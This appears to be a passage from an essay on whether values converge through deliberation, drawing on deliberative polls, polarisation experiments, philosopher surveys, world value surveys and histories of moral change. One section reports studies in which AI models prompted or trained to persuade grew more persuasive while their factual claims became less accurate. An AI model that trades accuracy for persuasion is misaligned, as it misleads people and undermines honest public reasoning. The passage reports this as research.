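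The researchers focused on the 26 policies that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most others in their party leaned the same way. By the end of the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20 of them, Fishkin and colleagues report a statistically significant fall in polarisation relative to the comparison group, whose views hardly changed.

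Some of the changes were large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent. Democratic support for rejoining rose too, and by the end of the weekend majorities in both parties were in favour.

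In the published figures for all 26 policies, the average gap between the parties was about 3.9 points before the weekend and 3.0 points after it. Three days of unusually good discussion therefore narrowed the gap by only a little under a quarter. On a few policies, including the Green New Deal and the expansion of oil and gas production, the parties moved slightly further apart.

Republicans and Democrats also often moved in the same direction instead of meeting in the middle. On immigration, both became more sympathetic to refugees and migrants, and the gap shrank mainly because Republicans started out less sympathetic and moved more. On several economic policies, Democrats moved towards the Republican position. The changes didn't mostly favour one party, which is some evidence that the organisers didn't either, though they could still have been biased on single issues.

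People who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 policies. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone at 10 can only stay there or come down. But the same limit applied to the comparison group, and the participants moved significantly more.

The weekend also made Democrats and Republicans feel warmer towards each other. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. These are still cold ratings, but the comparison group's ratings didn't rise. People with the most extreme views on policy warmed the most, possibly because they'd had the least contact with the other side before. Psychologists have long argued that contact reduces prejudice when people meet as equals and work together on a shared task with official support, and the organisers tried to provide these conditions.

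Fishkin and colleagues think that most partisans had heard only one side when they formed their views, so a fair account of the other side gave them something new to consider. Reading alone does not seem to be enough to change people's views. When researchers tested the parts of earlier Deliberative Polls separately, people who received information without discussing it changed little.

It is harder to say whether anyone's values changed. Democrats became less keen on a national minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour partly because they heard how much conditions differ between regions. They may have cared about poor workers as much as before and changed only a factual belief, which would not be a convergence of values.

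### Ten months later

The changes in policy views mostly did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 policies into one liberal-to-conservative score. In July 2020, ten months after the weekend, the scores had moved most of the way back to where they started. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the comparison group, the lasting effect seemed to disappear. The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources and then lived through a bitter presidential campaign.

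But the participants followed the campaign more closely than the comparison group, were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants who said how they would vote and by 4 points in the comparison group.

The researchers call this a civic awakening. That plausibly explains why participants paid more attention to politics, but it doesn't fully explain whom they voted for. In the statistical analysis, the policy views that people changed over the weekend account for roughly two percentage points of extra support for Biden. The 24-point difference between the two leads is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 voters switching candidates, so most of it remains unexplained. The two groups had similar backgrounds, even after some people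 dropped out. Still, people who give up a weekend to talk about politics may differ from others in ways that a survey misses.

Some changes lasted better in a later edition, which was held by video and covered elections. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* summary compares views before the event, at its end and three months later. Support for giving people with felony convictions the vote when they leave prison rose from 50 to 65 per cent, then fell to 58. Republican opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling places rose from 31 to 63 per cent and was still 59 per cent three months later. However, the organisers wrote the summary and chose to report policies on which the change had lasted. Three months is also much less time for views to revert than ten months.

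The follow-ups suggest that people can keep a habit of paying attention longer than they keep the opinions they formed while doing so. That would be useful in a long reflection, where the first conclusions would probably be wrong. But people who keep thinking may still disagree, and those who trust their own opinions more may also be harder to persuade.

### Clearer disagreement

Discussion can make collective decisions more stable even when it doesn't bring people closer to agreement. Majority preferences can't form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, if individual preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options fit on one line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation brings people closer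 to this pattern, using nine Deliberative Polls from the United States, Britain and Australia. The polls covered 13 issues in total, and participants ranked three to five options on each issue before and after discussing it.

Several of the polls asked Texans how their electricity companies should meet demand. If participants learn that coal is cheap and dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is the cleanest and most expensive, they can place all three on a line. Those who care most about cost will tend to rank them coal, gas, wind, and those who care most about clean air the reverse. A ranking of coal, wind, gas doesn't fit the line, because it puts the middle option last. For each issue, List and colleagues looked for the line that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people whose rankings it fitted.

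On seven issues that had received little public attention, this share rose from 49 to 63 per cent on average. On the three best-known issues (the future of the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and the size of New Haven's airport), it began at 75 per cent and didn't rise. The researchers suggest that years of ordinary public debate had already produced most of the effect that a weekend of deliberation could have.

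Learning seems to matter. Participants gained an average of about 22 points out of 100 on tests of factual knowledge. The share whose rankings fitted the line rose by 15 percentage points among those who ended with the most knowledge, and by 5 points among the rest. On the three best-known issues, this share rose among the more knowledgeable and fell among the others. This is some evidence that people worked out for themselves how the options were related, instead of copying the ranking of a party or politician they liked.

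At the same time, people agreed less about which option was best. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite fell by about 5 percentage points on average, and it rose on only four of the 13 issues. A group that is thinking well may therefore become more evenly divided even as its members come to understand their disagreement better.

In the long reflection, the same effect could end the voting cycle among settling the stars now, waiting, and banning settlement permanently. But this benefit might come early and then stop, because after a century of debate space settlement would be at least as familiar as the British monarchy was in 1996. The data include only three well-known issues, so we can't be confident about this.

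### Discussion among people who already agree

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers recruited 63 people in two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Small groups of people from the same city discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming. The researchers compared each person's views before and after, and found that liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. Members of the same group also came to think more alike, and the gap between the cities widened.

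Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded groups to hold more extreme views after discussion than before. One explanation is that members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose six supporters of settling the stars each know two arguments for it that the others don't, and all six know the same argument against it. After they talk, each knows twelve arguments for settlement and still only one against. All six might sensibly become more confident, even if there are twelve equally good arguments against settlement that none of them has heard.

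The other explanation is that people who want the group to think well of them may move a little further in the direction it admires. If everyone does this, the group's standard moves too, as in the competition to display virtue that Dai fears.

Fishkin's design differed from the Colorado experiment in several ways that could explain the opposite result. His groups contained both Democrats and Republicans. Written papers and expert panels supplied arguments that a group might not have thought of, and moderators made sure people discussed them. Participants did not have to reach a group verdict, and they gave their final answers in private.

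Privacy alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. The Colorado participants seem to have changed their minds, or at least to have done more than conform in public.

The two studies can't show which of the other differences matters most, because they changed all of them at once. A Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä gives better evidence. They put people with similar views on immigration in the same groups but gave them moderators, rules for discussion and balanced information, and the groups did not polarise. Good procedure may therefore prevent polarisation even among people who agree, although somebody has to supply the arguments they wouldn't think of.

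If people move freely between societies during the long reflection, as MacAskill hopes they will, and choose places where others share their values, each society will become more like Boulder or Colorado Springs. Discussion within each society would then tend to drive the societies apart. To prevent this, they would need regular and serious contact with one another, and each would have to keep hearing the best case against its own way of life.

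### Who speaks and who listens

A mixed group can still favour some of its members over others. Mendelberg reviews research on group discussion in *The Deliberative Citizen* and finds that some groups treat everyone as equals and listen with an open mind, but in others the attempt to deliberate backfires. She finds that social dynamics often explain both outcomes.

In a 1997 article, *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that asking for calm, reasonable arguments about the common good favors people who have much more practice at making them. Listeners also take some people more seriously than others before anyone has spoken. In American juries, for example, white men with good jobs tended to speak more and to become the foreman more often. People whom society already ignores may then lose an argument for reasons unrelated to its quality, and the group will regard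 the result as fair. Sanders suggested that people should also be able to give testimony by describing their own experience, without having to turn it into an argument about everyone's interests.

Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker compared how long men and women spoke in group discussions in an experiment published in 2012. They formed 94 groups of five people, each with zero to five women, and asked every group to choose a principle for redistributing income. Some groups decided by majority vote and others had to be unanimous. In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men.

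The gap depended on the voting rule. It disappeared when women were few but the group had to decide unanimously, and when women were many and the majority decided. Under majority rule, four men can outvote one woman, so they have little need to hear from her, but under a unanimity rule they need her consent and have to find out what she thinks.

A long reflection could not simply adopt a unanimity rule, because the veto that makes a majority listen would also let one person among 10 billion block any decision. Hanson's objection to a 90 per cent threshold would apply even more strongly. Unanimity might work better in small discussion groups whose conclusions then go to a wider vote.

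The organisers of America in One Room invited only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the debate about what should happen to them. Many participants had undocumented relatives or friends and spoke about their situation, and views moved sharply in the immigrants' favour. In a debate about settling the stars, the people with most to gain or lose would be those who might live there, and they would have no living relatives among the participants to speak for them.

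Researchers can also use the random groups in Deliberative Polls to look for undue influence. America in One Room had about 40 such groups. If people respond to the quality of arguments, groups that happen to start with different views should finish closer together. If they follow the majority or the most privileged people in the room, each group's result will depend on who those people are. *Deliberative Distortions?* looks for these effects and finds that they depend on how the organisers design the discussion. Organisers of a long reflection could run the same test by giving many separate groups the same question and checking whether their answers converge.

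### Skilled partisans

Even a person who gets to speak and hears every argument may judge the evidence by whether it suits her side. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues tested this by showing about 1,100 Americans a table of results from an invented study. One version was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. These patients did better without the cream, since 25 per cent of users got worse, compared with 16 per cent of non-users. But the cream looks good at a glance, because many more users than non-users improved.

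Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and his colleagues also swapped the column headings for some people, so that the correct answer favoured gun control for some participants and counted against it for others.

People who were good with numbers did better on the question about skin cream. On the question about guns, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan suggested that numerate people use their skill selectively, looking more closely only when they dislike their first impression.

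The most striking part of Kahan's result, that bias grows with numerical skill, has not held up well. A 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues didn't confirm it, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between the two in a large, nationally representative American sample. People do seem to judge political evidence more favourably when they like its conclusion, but it is doubtful that intelligence makes this worse. If it did, that would be a problem for the long reflection, because the highly intelligent participants MacAskill envisions might use their intelligence to defend what they already believed.

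Part of this behaviour may also be reasonable. Someone who has read ten good studies showing that a policy works should be suspicious of an eleventh that contradicts them and check it for mistakes. That suspicion would be wrong only in someone who had not read the ten, or who had trusted them because she liked their conclusions.

Kahan's participants also worked alone, and nobody was going to question their answers. Psychologists have found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify a judgement, or when it will affect somebody's life. In a mixed group, a conservative who accepts the misleading reading of the table may be sitting next to a liberal who is eager to find the mistake. The group can be unbiased even if each member is biased, as long as both sides are present and willing to admit an error when someone points it out. The large changes of view in Dallas, including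 among people with the most extreme opinions, suggest that many partisans are willing to do this.

### AI as mediator and persuader

Skilled human moderators and balanced briefings are expensive. If 10 billion people met in groups of ten, they would need a billion moderators. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues consider whether technology could extend the benefits of deliberation to a whole society. The video platform that Stanford uses has an automated moderator, and by 2024 it had handled as many as 1,000 people in 104 groups at once.

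Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system as a mediator in experiments they published in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that free and equal discussion makes collective decisions legitimate. People in small British groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted several statements that it predicted the group would support. The participants ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the system produced a revised version. Across several experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

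Tessler's system was an early one, and its successors write and reason much better. But it aimed at statements people would endorse, so a more capable mediator would not necessarily get a group closer to the truth. Both sides of the dispute about space could endorse the statement that humanity should treat the stars with care, because it commits them to nothing. A good mediator may also find real common ground that people had overlooked because they disliked each other. To tell which has happened, one could ask the participants separately what the statement forbids.

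AI can also argue for one side. In a 2025 study led by Kobi Hackenburg, almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Models became considerably more persuasive when they were trained to persuade or told to fill their replies with factual claims. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

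These findings weaken one possible sign of convergence, which is that people change their minds after hearing reasons, without threats or bribes. Persuasion is evidence of a good argument only if bad arguments persuade less. One way to check is to have equally skilled advocates argue both sides. Suppose that an AI system moves people 10 points towards settling the stars when it argues for settlement, and moves a similar audience 9 points the other way when it argues against. Nearly all the movement would then be due to the advocate's skill, and at most about a point to the strength of the case.

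If every faction had an equally good AI advocate, the advocates' effects might roughly cancel out and let the better arguments win. Unequal access would be more dangerous. A faction that had a better system, or controlled which systems other people could use, might get almost everyone to sincerely agree with it, leaving few people to object.

### From weekends to centuries

Nobody in these experiments reflected on value for longer than a few days. Repeating the discussion many times would not necessarily have a larger effect. Suppose two parties start 4 points apart and meet every year for a weekend that closes a quarter of the gap. If the changes lasted, the parties would be about 0.2 points apart after ten years. If ordinary life undid every change before the next meeting, they would start every weekend 4 points apart. If they drifted halfway back to 4 points between meetings, the gap would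 settle at 3.2 points before each weekend and 2.4 after it.

The limit in this calculation comes from the conditions of everyday life. The participants in Dallas went back to a society in the middle of an election campaign, whereas a society in the middle of a long reflection might reward people for taking opponents seriously. Schools and newspapers could then supply some of what the moderators and briefing papers did. But a society could equally well sort its members into separate communities like those in Colorado. The experiments show that surroundings matter, which gives some reason to think that people now disagree more than they would in better conditions, but they don't show how much disagreement would remain.

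Most of the experiments also measured support for particular policies instead of deeper values. The edition of America in One Room about elections was a partial exception. It asked participants how much they supported the goal of letting everyone vote who wants to. Support rose from 75 to 92 per cent and was still at 85 per cent three months later, but most people in both parties already supported that goal. No experiment has taken people who want entirely different things from the future, given them years to consider every argument, and recorded how many still disagreed.

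Higher stakes could make people deliberate better or worse. People who thought their decision would determine the future of the galaxy might take far more care than people filling in a questionnaire, but they would also have far more reason to bluff, punish defectors and stay loyal to allies. The participants in Dallas risked almost nothing by admitting a mistake, since none of them stood to lose a career or a fortune if the other side won.

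The organisers also faced little pressure. They could find advisers with opposing views who agreed on a fair summary of each argument, partly because nobody gained much by controlling the committee. In a long reflection, whoever wrote the briefing papers, trained the moderators or chose the experts would influence what billions of people believed. Factions that expected to lose a fair debate would first try to control who got those jobs.

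## Surveys of how the values of philosophers and publics change

Surveys cover decades instead of days, and their respondents live ordinary lives, without moderators or balanced briefings. Professional philosophers are an obvious group to survey because they spend their careers on the kind of question a long reflection would try to answer. Surveys of national publics show what happens to values when whole societies read, argue, grow richer and bring up children for forty years.

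### What philosophers believe

In 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 7,685 philosophers around the world which views they accepted or leaned towards on up to 100 questions. About 23 per cent completed this PhilPapers Survey. Moral realism had 62 per cent support and anti-realism 26 per cent. Support was much more evenly divided among the main theories of right and wrong. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 37 per cent; deontology, which starts from duties and rights, had 32 per cent; and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, had 31 per cent. Some people chose more than one theory. Virtue ethics alone was chosen by 25 per cent, and each of the others alone by fewer.

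Philosophers agreed more about some practical questions. In the same survey, 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. They agreed less about what is ultimately good, which the long reflection would have to decide. About 53 per cent thought that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life go well whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Another 19 per cent thought a life goes well when people get what they want, and 13 per cent thought only experiences count. On environmental ethics, 42 per cent favoured a view centred on human beings and 51 per cent favoured one that isn't. This division resembles the dispute over whether untouched worlds matter.

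Seventy per cent also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, people might remain divided even after perfect reflection.

Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of these questions in 2009, so they could see how views had changed in eleven years. The figures below are for people who answered both times, and count only those who chose a single answer.

| View | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
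|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Deontology | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0 | 18.7 |

Support for moral realism grew slightly, but support became more evenly divided among the three theories of right and wrong. The chance that two randomly chosen members of this group favoured the same theory fell from about 16 to 13 per cent. Part of that fall may be because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to endorse several answers at once. But the group also agreed less about the trolley problem, one of the most discussed examples in ethics, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. The share who said that the trolley should be diverted fell from 75 per cent in 2009 to 67 per cent in 2020.

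Most of the changes in this group were under two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But these are net changes, so the totals would stay the same if 50 realists became anti-realists and 50 anti-realists became realists. The surveys were also only eleven years apart, about a thousandth of a 10,000-year reflection. If realism kept gaining 1.5 points every eleven years, every philosopher would be a realist in a little over three centuries, though two surveys can't show whether the trend will last that long.

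A profession's views can also change without anyone changing their mind. Views across departments shifted differently from those of the individuals who answered both surveys, and much of the difference came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first. People's existing views can also affect what they study. Excluding those who gave some other answer, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The arguments may have persuaded some specialists, but believers are probably also more likely to choose the subject.

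Conformity doesn't explain these results well. Answers were anonymous by default, and philosophers are split three ways over what makes acts wrong, which would not be the case if they all followed the majority.

### Why philosophers have not converged

Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have converged less on the truth about the big questions of their subject than scientists have in theirs. These questions include how the mind relates to the body, whether people have free will and what the basic principles of morality are. He counts the questions that looked big at the start of a period, because questions settled since then no longer look big and would drop out of the comparison.

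Ideally, he would have surveys from 1809 and 1909, but without them he compares two famous lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out in 1900, and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes the same lack of convergence despite long growth in how much professional philosophers publish, so more people and more time have evidently not been enough to produce agreement.

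Chalmers thinks the immediate reason is that philosophers can usually deny a premise without giving up much. Mathematicians argue from axioms and scientists from observations, which their opponents can hardly reject. Suppose a philosopher argues that happy lives are good, that more good is better than less, and that humanity should therefore fill the galaxy with happy people. Someone who wants to leave the galaxy alone can reply that it is good to make existing people happy, but not good to create new happy people. She may have found the first premise plausible before she saw where it led, but nobody can show that she is wrong to give it up. She has had to refine her view, and the two sides now disagree in a more sophisticated way.

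A popular reply is that philosophy looks unsuccessful because questions leave the field once people find reliable ways to answer them. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy this way. Philosophers still disagree because they kept the questions that nobody yet knew how to answer. Chalmers accepts part of this, but he points out that the new sciences often left the original big question unanswered. Psychology, for example, hasn't settled how the mind relates to the body. The reply also doesn't explain why the remaining questions have proved so hard.

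Some moral questions have been settled without becoming part of a science. Chalmers gives the example of whether all people are equal, and suggests that philosophers' agreement on this reflects agreement in society generally. Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask philosophers whether slavery was wrong or whether women should have a place in civil society, though a survey in Kant's day might have found real disagreement about both. Surveys of questions still in dispute therefore understate how much philosophers have come to agree. But if philosophers changed their minds along with everyone else, their agreement is poor evidence that careful argument persuaded them, and some of it could be conformity.

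Anti-realists explain ethical disagreement more simply, by saying there is no moral truth for people to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, but he notes that it doesn't explain why philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is true. That question presumably has a right answer even if moral questions don't, yet philosophers have long argued about it without settling it. This weakens MacAskill's inference that if well-informed people failed to converge on a moral view, there might be no fact about which view is right.

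How the profession works may also matter. Chalmers mentions that philosophers may gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, and he thinks the American philosopher W. V. Quine's influence over the profession and its graduate students helped make one traditional distinction unpopular for decades. So academic philosophy may contain both too much disagreement and too much deference. A long reflection with better incentives might do better, but Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such factors explain the whole gap between philosophy and science. He leaves open whether humans are clever enough to answer the big questions, though the more intelligent participants MacAskill envisions might be able to answer them even if humans can't.

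### The direction of change and the distance between countries

Publics have moved in a clearer direction than philosophers. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel describe two shifts in the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples in many countries in waves since 1981. As countries industrialise, people move from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, towards secular and rational ones. As economies come to depend on knowledge and services, people move from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, towards self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and a say in decisions. Inglehart thought people who no longer had to worry about survival would care more about freedom.

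In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported that countries' values had grown further apart, though people everywhere might end up with much the same values if every country is on the path described above. They used answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and chose 40 questions about values that interviewers had asked in all seven survey waves. For each question, they measured the spread of the countries' average answers. The spread tended to grow over time on 27 of the 40. Between the first wave and the last, it rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent for euthanasia and by 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience.

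Inglehart and Welzel's account is about the direction in which values change, while Jackson and Medvedev measured how far apart countries' values are. Some of Jackson and Medvedev's figures show how both findings can be true. In the table, acceptance runs from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), and obedience is the percentage of people who called it an important quality in a child. The dates for the first pair of countries are approximate. For the second pair, "earlier" and "later" are each country's first and last surveys.

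| Question | Country | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of homosexuality, 2000 to 2020 | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | |
| Acceptance of divorce | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 | |
| Obedience in children | Australia | 39% | 18% | 7 to 31 points |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% | |

Canada and Hong Kong were about equally rich in 2000, and average income roughly doubled in both over the next twenty years. People in both places became more accepting of homosexuality, as Inglehart and Welzel would expect, but Canadians moved further, so the gap grew by half. Views on divorce followed the same pattern in Australia and Pakistan. On obedience, however, Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions, which a difference in speed can't explain. Across the seven questions on which countries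 diverged most, average views in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more liberal, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

The effect of wealth therefore seems to vary by region. In Europe, richer countries tended to have more unusual values by world standards, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such link in Asia or Africa. Over the seven waves, countries' values also grew more similar within regions and less similar between them. The association between living near each other and having similar values roughly doubled in strength.

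The countries whose citizens agree most with each other also tend to differ most from the rest of the world. In Sweden and Norway, people increasingly agree that divorce and abortion are justifiable, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different values. This resembles the result of the Colorado experiment, although nobody has shown that discussion caused this pattern.

The divergence may not continue. Most of it happened in the first five waves, after which the spread levelled off on the questions where answers had diverged most. In 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Forty questions are also a small sample of what people care about, and a different set might give a different result.

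These interviews can't show whether people came to share values or only conformed to those around them. A Pakistani who privately accepts divorce may have good reason not to tell an interviewer, and so may a Canadian who disapproves of homosexuality. If many people in both countries gave the answer their neighbours expected, their private views would differ less than their recorded answers. Governments face similar pressures. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe in the Forethought essay that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. The pretence shows that democracy has become respectable to profess, but those governments haven't come to value it.

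The essay also suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suit modern economies, or because countries that resemble each other gain more from trade. In either case, the trend could stop if conditions changed, even if nobody had found a better argument against those values.

### Whether better arguments gain ground

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues have studied whether arguments help to drive these trends. In 2019, they published an analysis of 44 years of American opinion polls, covering 74 moral issues according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. They relied on earlier research suggesting that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, but that arguments about loyalty, authority and purity mainly persuade conservatives. People recruited online judged which kinds of argument supported each side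 of an issue. The researchers then checked whether opinion had moved towards the side better supported by arguments about harm and fairness.

The greater a position's advantage in such arguments, the faster it gained support, among conservatives as well as liberals. Opinion changed very quickly on same-sex marriage, whose supporters appeal to fairness while its opponents appeal mostly to authority and purity. It changed more slowly on active euthanasia and banning pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments, and hardly moved on abortion.

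Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They asked people in Greece and the United States which arguments supported each position, and estimated worldwide trends from two large international survey programmes, including the World Values Survey. Positions better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty again tended to become more popular, especially in societies where people rely more on such arguments. For some countries the researchers had only two surveys to compare, so individual national trends are very uncertain, but pooling the countries reduces this uncertainty. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings of ordinary behaviour from the early 2000s with recent ones from more than 20 societies. It also finds a shared direction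 of change and lasting differences between societies.

The model behind these studies can explain how countries could move in the same direction and still grow apart. Suppose that in each round, everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person, who defends his own opinion. A liberal who disagrees changes her mind half the time if the argument is for the opinion with the advantage, and a quarter of the time if it is for the other opinion. A conservative who disagrees changes his mind half the time in either case. At the start, 20 per cent of each group hold the opinion with the advantage.

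In a society where two thirds of people are liberals, 59 per cent hold that opinion after 10 rounds, 90 per cent after 20, and nearly everyone after 40. Where only a third are liberals, the figures are 40, 64 and 92 per cent. The gap between the two societies grows from zero to 19 points, then to 26, before shrinking to 8. Someone who studied only the first 20 rounds would report divergence, although the societies were on their way to agreement. Jackson and Medvedev's figures might come from the early part of such a process, but they would look much the same if the slower countries later stopped halfway. The model also can't easily account for countries that move in the opposite direction, as Pakistan did on obedience.

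A correlation between arguments and trends doesn't prove that the arguments caused the trends. Americans also had more openly gay friends and relatives during these decades, and saw more gay characters on television. Either could have changed their minds about same-sex marriage without any argument. Nobody has directly tested the researchers' other assumption, that the balance of arguments on each issue stayed roughly the same over the years.

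Experiments can test the mechanism more directly, though earlier ones gave mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues and found some support for the theory. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, found that the link between discussing politics often and holding liberal moral opinions was different for liberals and for conservatives. But people with strong opinions may talk about them more, so this finding can't show how the discussions affected their opinions.

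Much of the change in American opinion came from people changing their answers, not only from younger generations replacing older ones. In one analysis of the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, people born in the same years gave more liberal answers over time on 48 per cent of the questions and more conservative answers on 11 per cent. Some may have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer, since most interviews were face to face. Conformity is unlikely to explain the views of the first supporters of gay rights, who had to disagree with almost everyone they knew. It becomes a more plausible explanation once a view is popular, because opponents then face the social penalty.

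People may also conform to a majority that doesn't exist. Americans overestimate how far public opinion has moved in a liberal direction. For instance, they believe that support for gun control has grown, when it has fallen. Someone who wrongly thinks that nearly everyone now disagrees with her may keep quiet, so preference falsification can begin with an honest mistake about what others think.

The model doesn't rule out conformity. Its conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, so they change their opinions only because a growing share of the people they meet hold the favoured one. As with DeGroot's averaging, the same equations would describe conservatives who only copied other people. The kind of argument does matter to the model's liberals, but an argument that appeals to most people need not be a good one. If most people responded to arguments about purity and only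 some to arguments about harm, the model would predict steady movement in the opposite direction. Reasons therefore matter in the model, but they lead people to the truth only if the arguments people find persuasive are also the best ones.

Someone also has to make the arguments. Strimling told Nautilus that "you need to deploy effective arguments" and make sure people are discussing the question. The Forethought essay points out that many past reforms depended on victims who could protest and organise, which chickens in factory farms cannot do. Nearly half the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought it was wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, yet people around the world eat far more of it than they used to.

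If Strimling and his colleagues are right, opinion on settling the stars would probably change slowly. Supporters could argue that a ban would deny billions of people a happy life, and opponents could argue that settlement would expose billions to war. Both arguments are about harm, so neither side would have the clear advantage that supporters of same-sex marriage had. Opinion might stay divided for as long as it has on abortion, or much longer.

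## Historical cases of moral change and the part played by power

Surveys of moral opinion go back less than a century, but historians can trace some moral changes from beginning to end. In 1750, slavery was legal across much of the world, and few Europeans publicly called for its abolition. Today no country's law allows it and hardly anyone defends it. A long reflection might produce more agreements like this if better reasons produced this one. But if governments and navies imposed it, an agreement about settling the stars might also depend on who had the most military power.

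### Huemer's argument from moral progress

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that humanity has been growing more liberal for thousands of years, and that moral truth best explains the change. He calls values liberal if they treat people as moral equals, respect the dignity of individuals and oppose needless violence and coercion. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments stopped torturing suspected witches, women gained the vote, and democracy spread from no country in 1800 to about half of all countries. Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

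Many anti-realists say that people's moral beliefs come from their genes or their upbringing, neither of which is a reliable guide to moral truth. Huemer replies that genes change far too slowly to explain the trend, including the change in American racial attitudes in the 1960s. Upbringing, he argues, explains why a child today thinks slavery is wrong, but not why her culture came to teach this. If each change had a separate explanation, it would be a great coincidence that they all went in the same direction. Industrial economies may have had less use for slaves, for example, but that wouldn't explain why people also turned against torture and came to see war as less glorious.

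Huemer thinks moral progress comes in small steps because people can rarely see far beyond the errors of their own time. In the 17th century, John Locke argued that governments should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists. Once people had accepted his argument, later reformers could go further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. On his view, if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, one could predict that people would eventually reject it, but he doesn't claim that injustice acts on people's brains.

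But the same advantages would help any cause that educated people favoured. In the early 20th century, many scientists, writers and politicians supported eugenics, and several democracies sterilised people by force. Huemer could answer that later reformers corrected this, but revulsion at Nazi crimes also did much to discredit eugenics.

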